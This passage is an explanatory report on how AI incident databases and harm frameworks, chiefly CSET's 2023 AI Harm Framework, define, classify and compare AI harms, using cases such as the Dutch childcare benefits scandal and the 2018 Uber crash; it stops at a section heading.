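# Classifying AI harms: structured frameworks and whether shared categories make incidents comparable

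## What AI incident records contain and why a list of harms is not enough

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, fraudsters cloning a woman's voice to extort money from her father, and a lawyer filing a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot made up. Several organisations collect public accounts of such events, and researchers, journalists and policymakers use these collections to learn which systems go wrong, how, and who is harmed.

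Accounts of AI incidents are easier to collect than to compare. Two people can read the same news story and disagree about whether anyone was harmed, whether the harm was discrimination or financial loss, and whether the software contributed much to it. Structured harm frameworks try to settle such questions in advance with rules for deciding whether an event is an AI harm, what kind it is, what caused it and who suffered it. The best known is the AI Harm Framework, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in July 2023. People who build such frameworks hope that shared categories will let regulators and researchers compare incidents and learn from the comparison.

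### Four public sources

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the idea came from aviation, where investigators record dangerous events as well as accidents, and from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors. Most reports are news articles, and in March 2023 more than 99 percent of them were in English, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which introduced the CSET framework. In September 2026 the highest incident number on the AIID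 home page was 1697. The number of live records may be a little lower, since editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largely automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). It draws on news articles from a service called Event Registry, and language models sort the events and write the summaries. The monitor held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026.

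AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is independent of government and industry. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the catalogue entry for the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, and later opened to the public. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes automated systems that many people would not call AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reports that it contains more than 2,200 incidents drawn from media coverage.

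The fourth source, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, takes its 1,600 incidents from the AIID. A language model processes the reports and labels each incident by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. Adding the tracker's incidents to the AIID's therefore counts the same events twice.

AIM has roughly twelve times as many entries as the AIID. Both cover the same world, so the gap must come from how they collect events and define an incident.

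### Two definitions of an incident

In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. In a "near harm" event, the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. The editors count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A danger that has not yet produced any event counts as an "issue", such as a class of models that a paper has shown to be open to attack.

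The OECD's definition appears in Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. An incident there is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
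- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

The definitions differ on harm that almost happened. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. They call this near harm and count it as an incident. Read literally, the OECD's definition makes it only a hazard, because nobody lost anything. Yet when bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated photographs, the OECD's monitor labelled the case an incident on the grounds that the harm was "narrowly averted". The published definition therefore does not fully predict how the monitor's software will classify a case.

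AIM's hazards also include much that the AIID would never record as an incident. In early December 2026, they included a speech in which the head of MI6 warned of catastrophic AI risks, and Tesla's announcement that it aims for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. The AIID's editors presume that forecasts and speculative scenarios without an event stay out of the incident records. AIM's headline total therefore includes hazards as well as harms. In the earlier snapshot that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used, 5,312 of 14,530 entries, or 37 percent, were hazards.

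### From a list to a taxonomy

The simplest record of AI harms is a list of events, each labeled with a few words such as "privacy", "bias" or "financial harm". This works well enough for the list's author, who remembers what the labels meant, but anyone else has to guess.

Hoffmann and Frase distinguish two alternatives to a list of harms, frameworks and taxonomies. A framework defines the elements an analyst must look for and how they fit together. It can leave a lot open. CSET's framework, for example, requires an AI system to be present but lets each user decide what counts as AI. A taxonomy fills in those gaps so that a person or a program can apply the framework to data. Annotation means reading the reports on an incident and assigning the taxonomy's values. A database can have several taxonomies, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three: one from CSET that classifies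 harms, one called Goals, Methods, and Failures that covers technical causes, and one from MIT that covers both cause and type of risk. But as of July 2026, nobody had applied any of them across the full database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

The extra structure first provides a test for inclusion. The AIID's editors check five things about each candidate: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the outcome, whether there was harm or credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. This test excludes cases that a casual list would probably keep. For example, if a company's AI programme exposes employee data because conventional access controls were badly set, the editors leave the event out because the AI didn't cause the exposure. They also leave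 out a chatbot outage unless somebody suffered real consequences.

Events that pass the test go into defined categories. In CSET's taxonomy for the AIID, physical injury starts at scraped skin, and financial loss includes failing to get money as well as losing it. Two annotators who follow these definitions should classify the same event the same way, even if they find the boundaries odd.

Fixed fields with permitted values make the records searchable. In MIT's taxonomy, the entity responsible is classed as human, AI or other. The AIID has separate fields for the system's developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors fill all four from a shared vocabulary so that a company's name is spelled the same way in every record.

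A lot depends on the written rules for doubtful cases. An incident can be hard to date, for example, because some harms build up over years. The AIID's guide ranks the options: the date of the harmful event if there is one, then the date on which harm first occurred, and so on down to the publication date of a news story as a last resort. The codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, has rules for uncertain harm. Coders ignore harm that a source presents only as a fear, treat harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported, and enter "unknown" when no passage supports a value. They must also back every label with a verbatim quotation so that someone else can check it.

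### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros, sometimes over very small mistakes. DutchNews.nl (2024), covering a parliamentary inquiry, also reported that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

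The Dutch tax office relied partly on a risk classification model that scored benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate and treated a second nationality as a risk factor (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The data protection authority found the office's approach, including its algorithms, unlawful and discriminatory (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In 2021 the authority fined the office €2.75 million for what it called discriminatory practices (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

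In an ad hoc list, all this might appear as "Dutch tax office: bias, financial harm". Both labels are correct, but a reader could not tell from them what the software did, which people it disadvantaged or who ran it, and so could not judge whether the case resembles a bank's credit model or another city's welfare checks.

The structured version below combines fields from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* with the harm types that Hoffmann and Frase assign to the case.

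| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible harm (material, observable) | Financial loss: benefits stopped, households in debt | Hoffmann and Frase |
| Intangible harm (not directly observable) | Differential treatment: immigrant families accused disproportionately | Hoffmann and Frase |
| Basis of the unequal harm | Nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status | AI Incident Database |
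| Harmed parties | Dutch families; Dutch Tax Authority | AI Incident Database |
| System's role | First filter: officials then examined the claims with the highest risk label | AI Incident Database |
| Deployer | Dutch Tax Authority | AI Incident Database |
| Developer | Unknown | AI Incident Database |
| Sector | Public administration | AI Incident Database |
| Incident date | 1 September 2018 | AI Incident Database |

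If other records have the same fields, a researcher can find every recorded incident in which a public body's system treated people differently because of their nationality, which was not possible with the list entry.

The record's tidy form hides some problems, though. The tax authority is listed as a harmed party alongside the families it accused, so a simple count of harmed parties gives the agency the same weight as all the families together. The developer is listed as "unknown", but AI Incident Database editors attached a Politico article to the record which reports, citing the newspaper Trouw, that the tax authority developed the criteria for the risk profile. Two of the six attached reports are about a different system, a welfare algorithm in the city of Rotterdam. The date is also hard to reconcile with the current dating rules, since another attached report traces the false accusations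 back to 2013.

It is harder to decide how much of the scandal belongs in an AI record. According to the Politico article, the system went into service in 2013. The wrongful demands began in 2004, and the mother whose story opens the article received her letter in 2012. If those dates are right, the system cannot have caused her ordeal or any of the earlier ones. CSET's framework requires a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. A single deployer field is also inadequate for recording who was responsible. The Dutch parliament's own report blamed the government, parliament and the courts as well, according to a summary by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

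### The argument for shared categories

Hoffmann and Frase argue for a common approach by comparing two incident databases, the AIID and AIAAIC. Both showed steep growth in incidents, but their absolute numbers differed substantially, probably because the two projects used different definitions of harm and different collection methods. Analysts who work from different databases may then reach recommendations that nobody can reconcile. With a common structure, people could at least see where two datasets match and where they differ. Perset and colleagues argue that consistent reports would also let policymakers and organisations learn from harms elsewhere in the world and prevent similar ones.

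This is plausible, but it depends on five premises, and each could fail while the others hold.

(a) *Classifiers apply the categories in the same way.* If one annotator labels an incident "differential treatment" and another labels the same kind of incident "rights violation", differences between their totals mostly reflect how they label. The same problem can arise when software assigns the labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has spot-checked its language model's labels but has not completed a systematic validation.

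Records from different databases don't always have matching fields. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of child-related incidents, combined entries from several databases and kept the date format each one used. AIM's entries had a full date, but AIAAIC's usually had only a year, so the two can't be compared month by month.

(c) *Counts track harm, not just reporting or use.* Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that the AIID gained a cluster of records from Kosovo partly because he searched older local coverage. The cluster is not evidence that Kosovo suffers more AI harm than its neighbours. Use also affects counts, since a product with ten times as many users will produce more incidents even if it is no more dangerous.

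(d) *The authorities that receive reports use compatible categories.* Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set their own thresholds for what companies must report and are not bound by researchers' categories.

(e) *Comparison leads to learning.* Even consistent records prevent harm only if somebody changes a system, a rule or a habit because of what comparing them showed.

How complete and consistent the records need to be depends on how people use them. An official who is designing a benefits system and wants to find earlier cases like the Dutch one can tolerate gaps and some inconsistent labels, because the cases that do turn up are still instructive. A regulator who wants to say which company or country causes the most harm needs classifiers who agree, fields that match and counts that reflect how much harm occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which documents a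 collection of failures by AI agents, similarly lists case retrieval among the intended uses of its data, and vendor rankings and estimates of prevalence among the unsupported ones.

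## The 2023 CSET framework and its four conditions for an AI harm

Before researchers can compare AI harms, they have to agree on which events to compare. Hoffmann and Frase saw two obstacles to agreement. People's ideas of harm depend on local law, social norms and their own experience, and data sources differ in which facts they include and how those facts are coded. Hoffmann and Frase set out four conditions that every AI harm must meet and let each user fill in the details, rather than imposing one definition on everyone.

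CSET developed the conditions while annotating roughly 100 incidents in the AIID over about a year, refining its definitions as complications turned up. It also talked to other groups that were trying to characterise AI harm, including the OECD, the US standards agency NIST and the Responsible AI Collaborative. The team judged each possible element of the framework by whether it helped to describe an incident and whether it still let analysts group similar incidents. These aims conflict because every incident is unique when described in enough detail.

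Under the resulting framework, an AI harm requires:

1. an entity that experiences
2. a harm event or harm issue
3. with a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

A case that fails any of the four conditions is not an AI harm, however serious it is. Requiring an entity and a harm excludes harmless events, and requiring a direct link to an AI system excludes other kinds of harm.

### An entity that experiences the harm

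An entity can be a person, a group, a company, a product, a piece of infrastructure, a government agency or part of the natural environment. Hoffmann and Frase include this condition because harm is unlikely to occur unless somebody or something suffers it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* records a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber, in which the harmed parties are pedestrians in general and Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who died. Users of the framework decide whether a group as broad as "pedestrians" is specific enough. CSET's own taxonomy requires more precision for tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, than for intangible harm.

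The condition is hard to apply when harm is spread thinly over many people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a report that YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer. An annotator could name "society" as the harmed entity, but then the condition would exclude very little. The AIID's editors record such cases, though Paeth and colleagues say these incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

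### Harm events, near misses and harm issues

Hoffmann and Frase distinguish harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from harm issues, in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have. They separate the two because issues show developers which weaknesses to fix before anyone gets hurt, while events show how well existing safeguards work and sometimes reveal harms that nobody expected.

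They illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The car drives through the light, and the classification depends on what happens next:

- If the car hits and injures a pedestrian, this is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If nobody is near the junction, it is a harm issue without imminent harm, since the same fault could hurt someone later.

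A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent and only chance or an unusual intervention prevented it. CSET added this level when it adapted the framework to the AIID. The AIID's editors use "issue" more narrowly, since they classify near harm as an incident.

Hoffmann and Frase cite a near miss from 2016, in which a self-driving Uber ran a red light and nearly hit another car. It is part of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 8*, which covers Uber's street tests in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2017), Uber's mapping software failed to recognize at least six red lights. If another car or a pedestrian was nearby on only some of those occasions, the same fault produced either a near miss or a less urgent harm issue, depending on chance. An engineer looking for the fault would want to group all six together, but someone estimating how close people came to injury would want to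 separate them.

The boundary between an event and a near miss also depends on which harms the user counts. A pedestrian who leaps out of a car's way may be physically unhurt but badly frightened. Hoffmann and Frase list psychological harm as a possible intangible harm, so a user who records it could call this case a harm event. CSET's taxonomy for the AIID doesn't record psychological harm. It also doesn't distinguish events from issues for any intangible harm, because the distinction is less clear there and news reports seldom contain enough detail to make it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as unsettled.

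At the other end, users need to know how remote a possible harm can be before it stops being a harm issue. In an explainer for policymakers, CSET divides harms into four groups:

- Occurred harms have definitely happened.
- Probable harms involve a known weakness in a system that people are already using, with identifiable entities at risk.
- Implied harms have supporting evidence but no confirmed exposure. For example, a 2020 study trained a diagnostic system on common X-ray datasets and found that it underdiagnosed some groups of patients, but did not test the systems that hospitals were using.
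- Speculative harms depend on systems or conditions that do not exist, such as a US AI system that launches nuclear weapons by accident.

The explainer calls all four groups AI harms. This seems inconsistent with the framework, because a speculative harm has no actual AI system and no entity exposed to it. A user who applies the four conditions strictly would count probable and implied harms as issues but exclude speculative ones.

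### The direct link

Many hard cases depend on the link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events connecting the two, and require that the harm would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. Lawyers call the second requirement a "but-for" test.

The AI can be one of several causes, and it can harm people while working as intended or because someone misuses it or operates it incorrectly. But it isn't enough for an AI to be present. CSET's explainer gives the example of a child who runs up an expensive phone bill by dialing a random number. The phone may contain an AI assistant, but the assistant had nothing to do with the call. By contrast, the link is direct if a recruitment tool uses applicants' names to recommend candidates and its recommendations are discriminatory.

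The 2017 Delhi metro crash is the framework's main example of a harm that lacks the required link to an AI system. A driverless train broke through a depot wall during trials, days before the line was due to open. According to Scroll.in, the metro company said that the train was under manual control on its way to be washed and that the maintenance team had not checked the brakes. Business Standard reported that the company also said the person who took over the train had not checked them, so the train could not hold its position on a ramp and it hit the wall. Hoffmann and Frase conclude that the crash was not an AI harm.

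The Delhi case meets every condition except the direct link. The crash damaged property, the property had an owner, and Hoffmann and Frase accept that the train was AI-powered. The crash remains in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 31* because the database's editors do not have to follow CSET's definition. CSET's own earlier taxonomy had labelled it a "near miss", although the train went through a wall.

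The link is present in the 2018 Uber case. Hoffmann and Frase count Herzberg's death as an AI harm because the car's software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians and so reacted too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 45 mph. At that speed the car was a little over 110 metres away, which is normally enough to stop on a dry road. But the software never classified Herzberg correctly or predicted her path, and by the time it determined that a crash was imminent, its braking system could no longer handle the situation. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to do so.

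The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor safety procedures, weak state oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

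The two verdicts are compatible because the NTSB was trying to explain the crash and prevent another, while CSET's test only checks whether the AI's behaviour was necessary for the harm. Better software would probably have saved Herzberg, and so would an attentive operator. A but-for test identifies every such contributor without ranking them, so a count of deaths that meet CSET's conditions can include deaths for which AI was not mainly to blame.

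### Where the direct-link test strains

The phrase "absent or had behaved differently" combines two tests that can give different answers. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour that none of the hospital's doctors would have spotted either. The patient would have been treated in time if the software had caught the tumour, but would be just as ill if the hospital had never installed the software. The framework doesn't specify which test applies.

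Comparing the AI with a better-behaved one can also count too many cases as AI harms. A more capable control system in Delhi might have prevented the train from moving without working brakes, so in a sense the crash would not have happened if the AI had behaved differently. The requirement for a chain of events excludes this case because the automation was not driving. In the Uber crash, the software also failed to act, but it was controlling the car and detecting pedestrians was part of its job. Hoffmann and Frase don't state a rule for omissions, but their two verdicts fit the rule that an AI's failure to act counts only when acting was the system's task.

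But-for tests have a well-known problem with cases in which each of several causes was sufficient. Lawyers often illustrate it with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. In a hypothetical AI version, a benefits office stops payments if an algorithm flags a claim or if an official finds a missing signature, and one family's claim fails both checks. The payments would still have stopped if either check had been removed. Under the test, neither check therefore counts as a cause of the family's lost income, although something must have caused it.

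The framework has no rule for such cases, but it lets users write their own definition of a direct link. A user could add that an AI is also directly linked to a harm if its behaviour alone would have been enough to cause it. This would probably matter more in offices, banks and courts than on the roads, since officials and software in those settings often apply overlapping criteria to the same person.

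Misuse raises a similar difficulty. Hoffmann and Frase treat non-consensual deepfake pornography as an AI harm, even though the AI does what its user wants. A determined harasser without an AI tool could paste a victim's face onto a photograph with ordinary editing software, so a deepfake might fail the test if annotators ask whether the victim would have suffered similar abuse anyway. CSET's classification makes sense only if they ask instead about the particular image or video that the AI produced, which passes the test.

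The but-for question is often hard to answer because nobody outside the company knows what the system did. Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase, accept that the answer can be "unattainable". A law requiring companies to report would help when journalists lack facts that the developer has. But sometimes the developer doesn't have the facts either, because the logs were inadequate or someone destroyed them.

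The Uber red-light case shows how much the answer can depend on the source. After a video of one violation appeared in December 2016, Uber blamed and suspended the person monitoring the car. Two months later, Fortune relayed a New York Times report, based on internal documents and two anonymous employees, that the mapping software was at fault. An annotator would have found no direct link using Uber's first statement, but a clear one using the later report. The Delhi verdict also rests on an operator's statement blaming its staff rather than its technology. The detail about manual driving makes that account plausible, but it also comes from the company.

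CSET's taxonomy lets annotators answer "maybe" when the link is unclear, but its wording for "yes" is weaker than the framework's. According to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, "yes" means that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. The framework requires that the harm *would* not have occurred. Suppose a screening tool rejects a job applicant whom the employer might well have rejected anyway. This link meets the field definition but not the framework's requirement. If annotators followed the field definition, CSET's published data contain some links that don't qualify under the framework.

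### An AI system

Some harmful software is not AI. For decades, US doctors used a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. Hoffmann and Frase say the formula probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The harm is directly linked to the formula, but CSET's taxonomy does not count it as an AI harm because the formula is a fixed equation.

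The AI Incident Database's record of this case, *Incident 79*, is inconsistent about whether AI was involved. CSET's annotator recorded an intangible harm but noted, "There is no AI." The database's summary describes the formula's makers as developers and deployers of an AI system, and the automated labels from MIT's taxonomy list AI as the main cause. Someone who searches the database for healthcare harms caused by AI could therefore include or exclude the case, depending on which field they use.

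The kidney formula fails because of how CSET defined AI for its AIID taxonomy. The framework itself does not define AI, and Hoffmann and Frase give several reasons for this. No definition is universally accepted. Governments often keep theirs vague on purpose to avoid accidentally exempting a technology from regulation. Academic definitions tend to depend on how a system works internally, which public incident reports often don't reveal. The right scope also depends on the research question. A researcher studying automated decisions in general may want to include rule-based systems, while one studying generative AI wants a much smaller set.

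Annotators of real incidents need a definition of AI, however. CSET's taxonomy defines it as the ability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence. This definition covers machine learning and other contemporary AI techniques, but excludes rule-based and statistical algorithms and traditional automation.

To tell machine learning from a set of rules, an annotator needs to know something about how the system works internally. CSET identified the same problem in academic definitions. The taxonomy has a field for a system's tools and methods, but according to its instructions, annotators will probably lack the information to fill it in. They can again answer "maybe" when they cannot tell an AI from an automated or rule-based system.

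In their discussion of tangible harm, Hoffmann and Frase mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, as a prominent case involving an algorithmic system. But the flight-control software followed fixed rules, so the definition would probably exclude the crashes from CSET's taxonomy for the same reason as the kidney formula.

### Adapting the framework to a data source

Hoffmann and Frase call an adapted version of the framework a customization. They recommend six steps for creating one, and their own work on the AIID illustrates most of them.

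1. Users study the data and decide what they want to learn from it. CSET wanted to identify, track and reduce risks from AI. It noted that the AIID probably favoured newsworthy harms and often lacked technical detail.
2. They define an entity, a harm event, a harm issue, a direct link, AI and each category of harm. They also choose what else to record, such as the sector or the number of people injured.
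3. They change the structure to suit these definitions. CSET added near misses for tangible harm and merged events and issues for intangible harm.
4. They document their goals, definitions and changes, with examples of difficult cases. CSET published an annotation guide for this purpose.
5. They try the customization on representative incidents and refine whatever causes trouble.
6. They repeat the process.

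This freedom makes the framework easier to adopt, since a vehicle depot can count lost time as a harm and a civil rights group can focus on discrimination. But two organisations can both say they use the CSET framework and still mean different things by "AI", "harm" and "direct link". Hoffmann and Frase therefore recommend that each organisation record which parts it kept, how it defined them and which parts it dropped, so that others can see where the datasets match. They also encourage users to adopt established definitions where these exist.

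Documentation shows how databases differ, but it can't always make them comparable. Suppose one database includes rule-based software and another excludes it. If the broader database records the type of technology, an analyst can filter out the rule-based cases and compare the rest. But the analyst can't add those cases to the narrower database, which never collected them. Users who want comparable data should therefore collect broadly and label each condition separately, so that others can apply stricter definitions later.

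CSET's data for the AIID work in this way, because its annotators also classified incidents that turned out not to be AI harms. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give results for all the annotated incidents and for the subset that meets CSET's definition:

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
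| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 |

Education and law enforcement look almost equally affected before the incidents are filtered by CSET's definition, but afterwards law enforcement has more than twice as many as education. The numbers are small, and the charts don't show which condition removed each case. Even so, two analysts with the same records could rank the sectors differently just because one of them applied the definition.

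### How CSET applied its taxonomy

Before writing the framework, CSET created a first edition of its taxonomy in 2021 and used it to classify 100 AIID incidents. That edition had 28 fields, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, including one for whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. CSET marked 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear". The severity scale also combined actual harm and near misses, so an accident that killed someone could get the same rating as one that almost did.

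The second edition, which follows the 2023 framework, has 58 fields, including those for notes. It breaks the judgement about AI harm into smaller questions, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer produced it. For tangible harm, annotators first say whether there was loss, damage or injury, or a risk of it, whether or not AI played a part. They then answer separate questions about the AI system, its link to the harm and the harmed entity, and combine the answers into an overall assessment. The sequence for intangible harm is similar.

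The framework also includes eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether users already had it and whether the incident took place during a test, to help annotators judge whether harm was likely. According to Paeth and colleagues, these questions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. Two annotators classified every incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

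The annotation was slow and covered only part of the database. In a repository description that it later updated, CSET (2023) says it developed the taxonomy and applied it to "nearly 300" incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating. Paeth and colleagues found CSET classifications on 214 incidents. Hoffmann (2025) gives the number as "more than 200" in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which uses the annotated cases to identify six ways AI leads to harm.

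The figures of 214 and "more than 200" are consistent. The higher figure, just under 300, may include annotations that never passed review or work with the first edition, but none of the three sources explains the difference. Later work is unlikely to account for it, because Paeth and colleagues published their count in September 2024, after annotation had stopped. It is safest to say that CSET annotated between 214 and just under 300 incidents. The AIID held a little over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote, so 214 was somewhat more than a quarter of the database. With incident numbers now close to 1,700, even 300 would be less than a fifth.

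Hoffmann adds that CSET did not choose the incidents at random, so they do not represent the AIID at the time. The sector figures above therefore describe only the cases that CSET annotated. Paeth and colleagues say the framework was meant more to show what annotation could do than to solve the AIID's annotation problems.

The AI Incident Database still hosts the taxonomy but leaves contributors responsible for their own taxonomies, and nobody has taken over CSET's manual work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative based ten of the 13 harm categories in the automated AI Incident Tracker on CSET's taxonomy and added three of its own.

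## Types of harm, their severity and the people affected

Once annotators have decided that an event is an AI harm, they classify the harm by type. Hoffmann and Frase first separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, so a third party can watch it happen, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. An observer may see the cause and effects of intangible harm, but usually not the harm itself. For example, if a child watches a violent video on YouTube, an observer can see the video and the child's tears, but the video may also harm a child who doesn't cry.

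Hoffmann and Frase make this division because people agree more readily about material harm. CSET's annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for viewers, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. If a database keeps the two kinds of harm separate, such disagreements don't affect its figures for deaths and financial losses.

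Hoffmann and Frase suggest several categories of each kind, plus an "other" category for both:

- **Tangible:** financial loss, injury or other harm to people's health, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment.
- **Intangible:** detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy.

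CSET's taxonomy for the AIID covers all the tangible categories but only some of the intangible ones. It has fields for detrimental content, for differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and for harm to rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. CSET chose these because they were fairly common in the AIID, of interest to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. Privacy violations have no category of their own, so the taxonomy's total for intangible harm covers only selected types.

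Tangible harms can be minor, and intangible ones can be serious. A scraped knee is tangible. If police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face recognition match, the violation of that person's rights is intangible, though any lost wages are tangible. The arrest also shows that the division is not quite as clear as its definition. Anyone can observe and verify that a man spent a night in a cell, but rights violations count as intangible because people disagree about which acts violate a right.

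Whether tangible harm occurred can be debatable too. In the AI Incident Database's *How French welfare services are creating ‘robo-debt’*, a welfare office's software wrongly notified a woman that she owed €542. CSET's annotator recorded no financial harm. Under CSET's definition, a mistaken demand is not a financial loss until somebody pays it or goes without money because of it. An annotator who counted the time and cost of contesting the demand might have decided differently.

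### Nine harm types and seven risk domains

AIAAIC has a much finer classification. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, define nine harm types and 69 specific harms. More than 25 volunteers worked on the taxonomy from June 2023, drawing on over 1,500 entries in AIAAIC's repository. They repeatedly annotated a small sample and revised the definitions where they disagreed.

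| Harm type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, trauma, radicalisation |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings, loss of livelihood |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of benefits |
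| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, cultural dispossession |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, power concentration |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, excessive water use |

Abercrombie and colleagues compare their taxonomy with others and mark CSET's as lacking autonomy, psychological and reputational harms. CSET's default categories do omit all three, but Hoffmann and Frase name psychological and reputational harm as categories that users could add.

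An AIAAIC annotator can list any number of harms for an incident and marks each as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. Some of the specific harms overlap by design. If pollution makes many people ill, an annotator could enter both "personal health deterioration", which is physical, and "damage to public health", which is societal. Adding up the entries would then count the same illnesses twice.

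The MIT domain taxonomy began as a way to organise risks that researchers had written about. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and grouped them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
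6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Some of these are harms, such as discrimination, but others are ways of causing harm. Domain 4 is about what people do with AI, and most of domain 7 is about what can go wrong with the technology. A fatal crash and the camera that followed a bald head would both fit subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". Subdomain 4.3 covers scams, plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery, which harm their victims in very different ways. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, points out that the taxonomy has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage, which policymakers would probably want to know about.

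*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) finds some consensus among taxonomies on the broad areas that AI can harm, which include people's physical and psychological well-being, their rights, political and economic structures, culture and the environment. But individual frameworks are often incomplete. Those that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20.

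Frameworks can use the same label for different sets of harms. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. Their taxonomy puts leaks in subdomain 2.1 and malicious surveillance in 4.1, while CSET's framework has a single category, infringement of privacy, that could hold both. A researcher who compared "privacy" totals from the two would be comparing different sets of events.

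### The Dutch benefits scandal in three taxonomies

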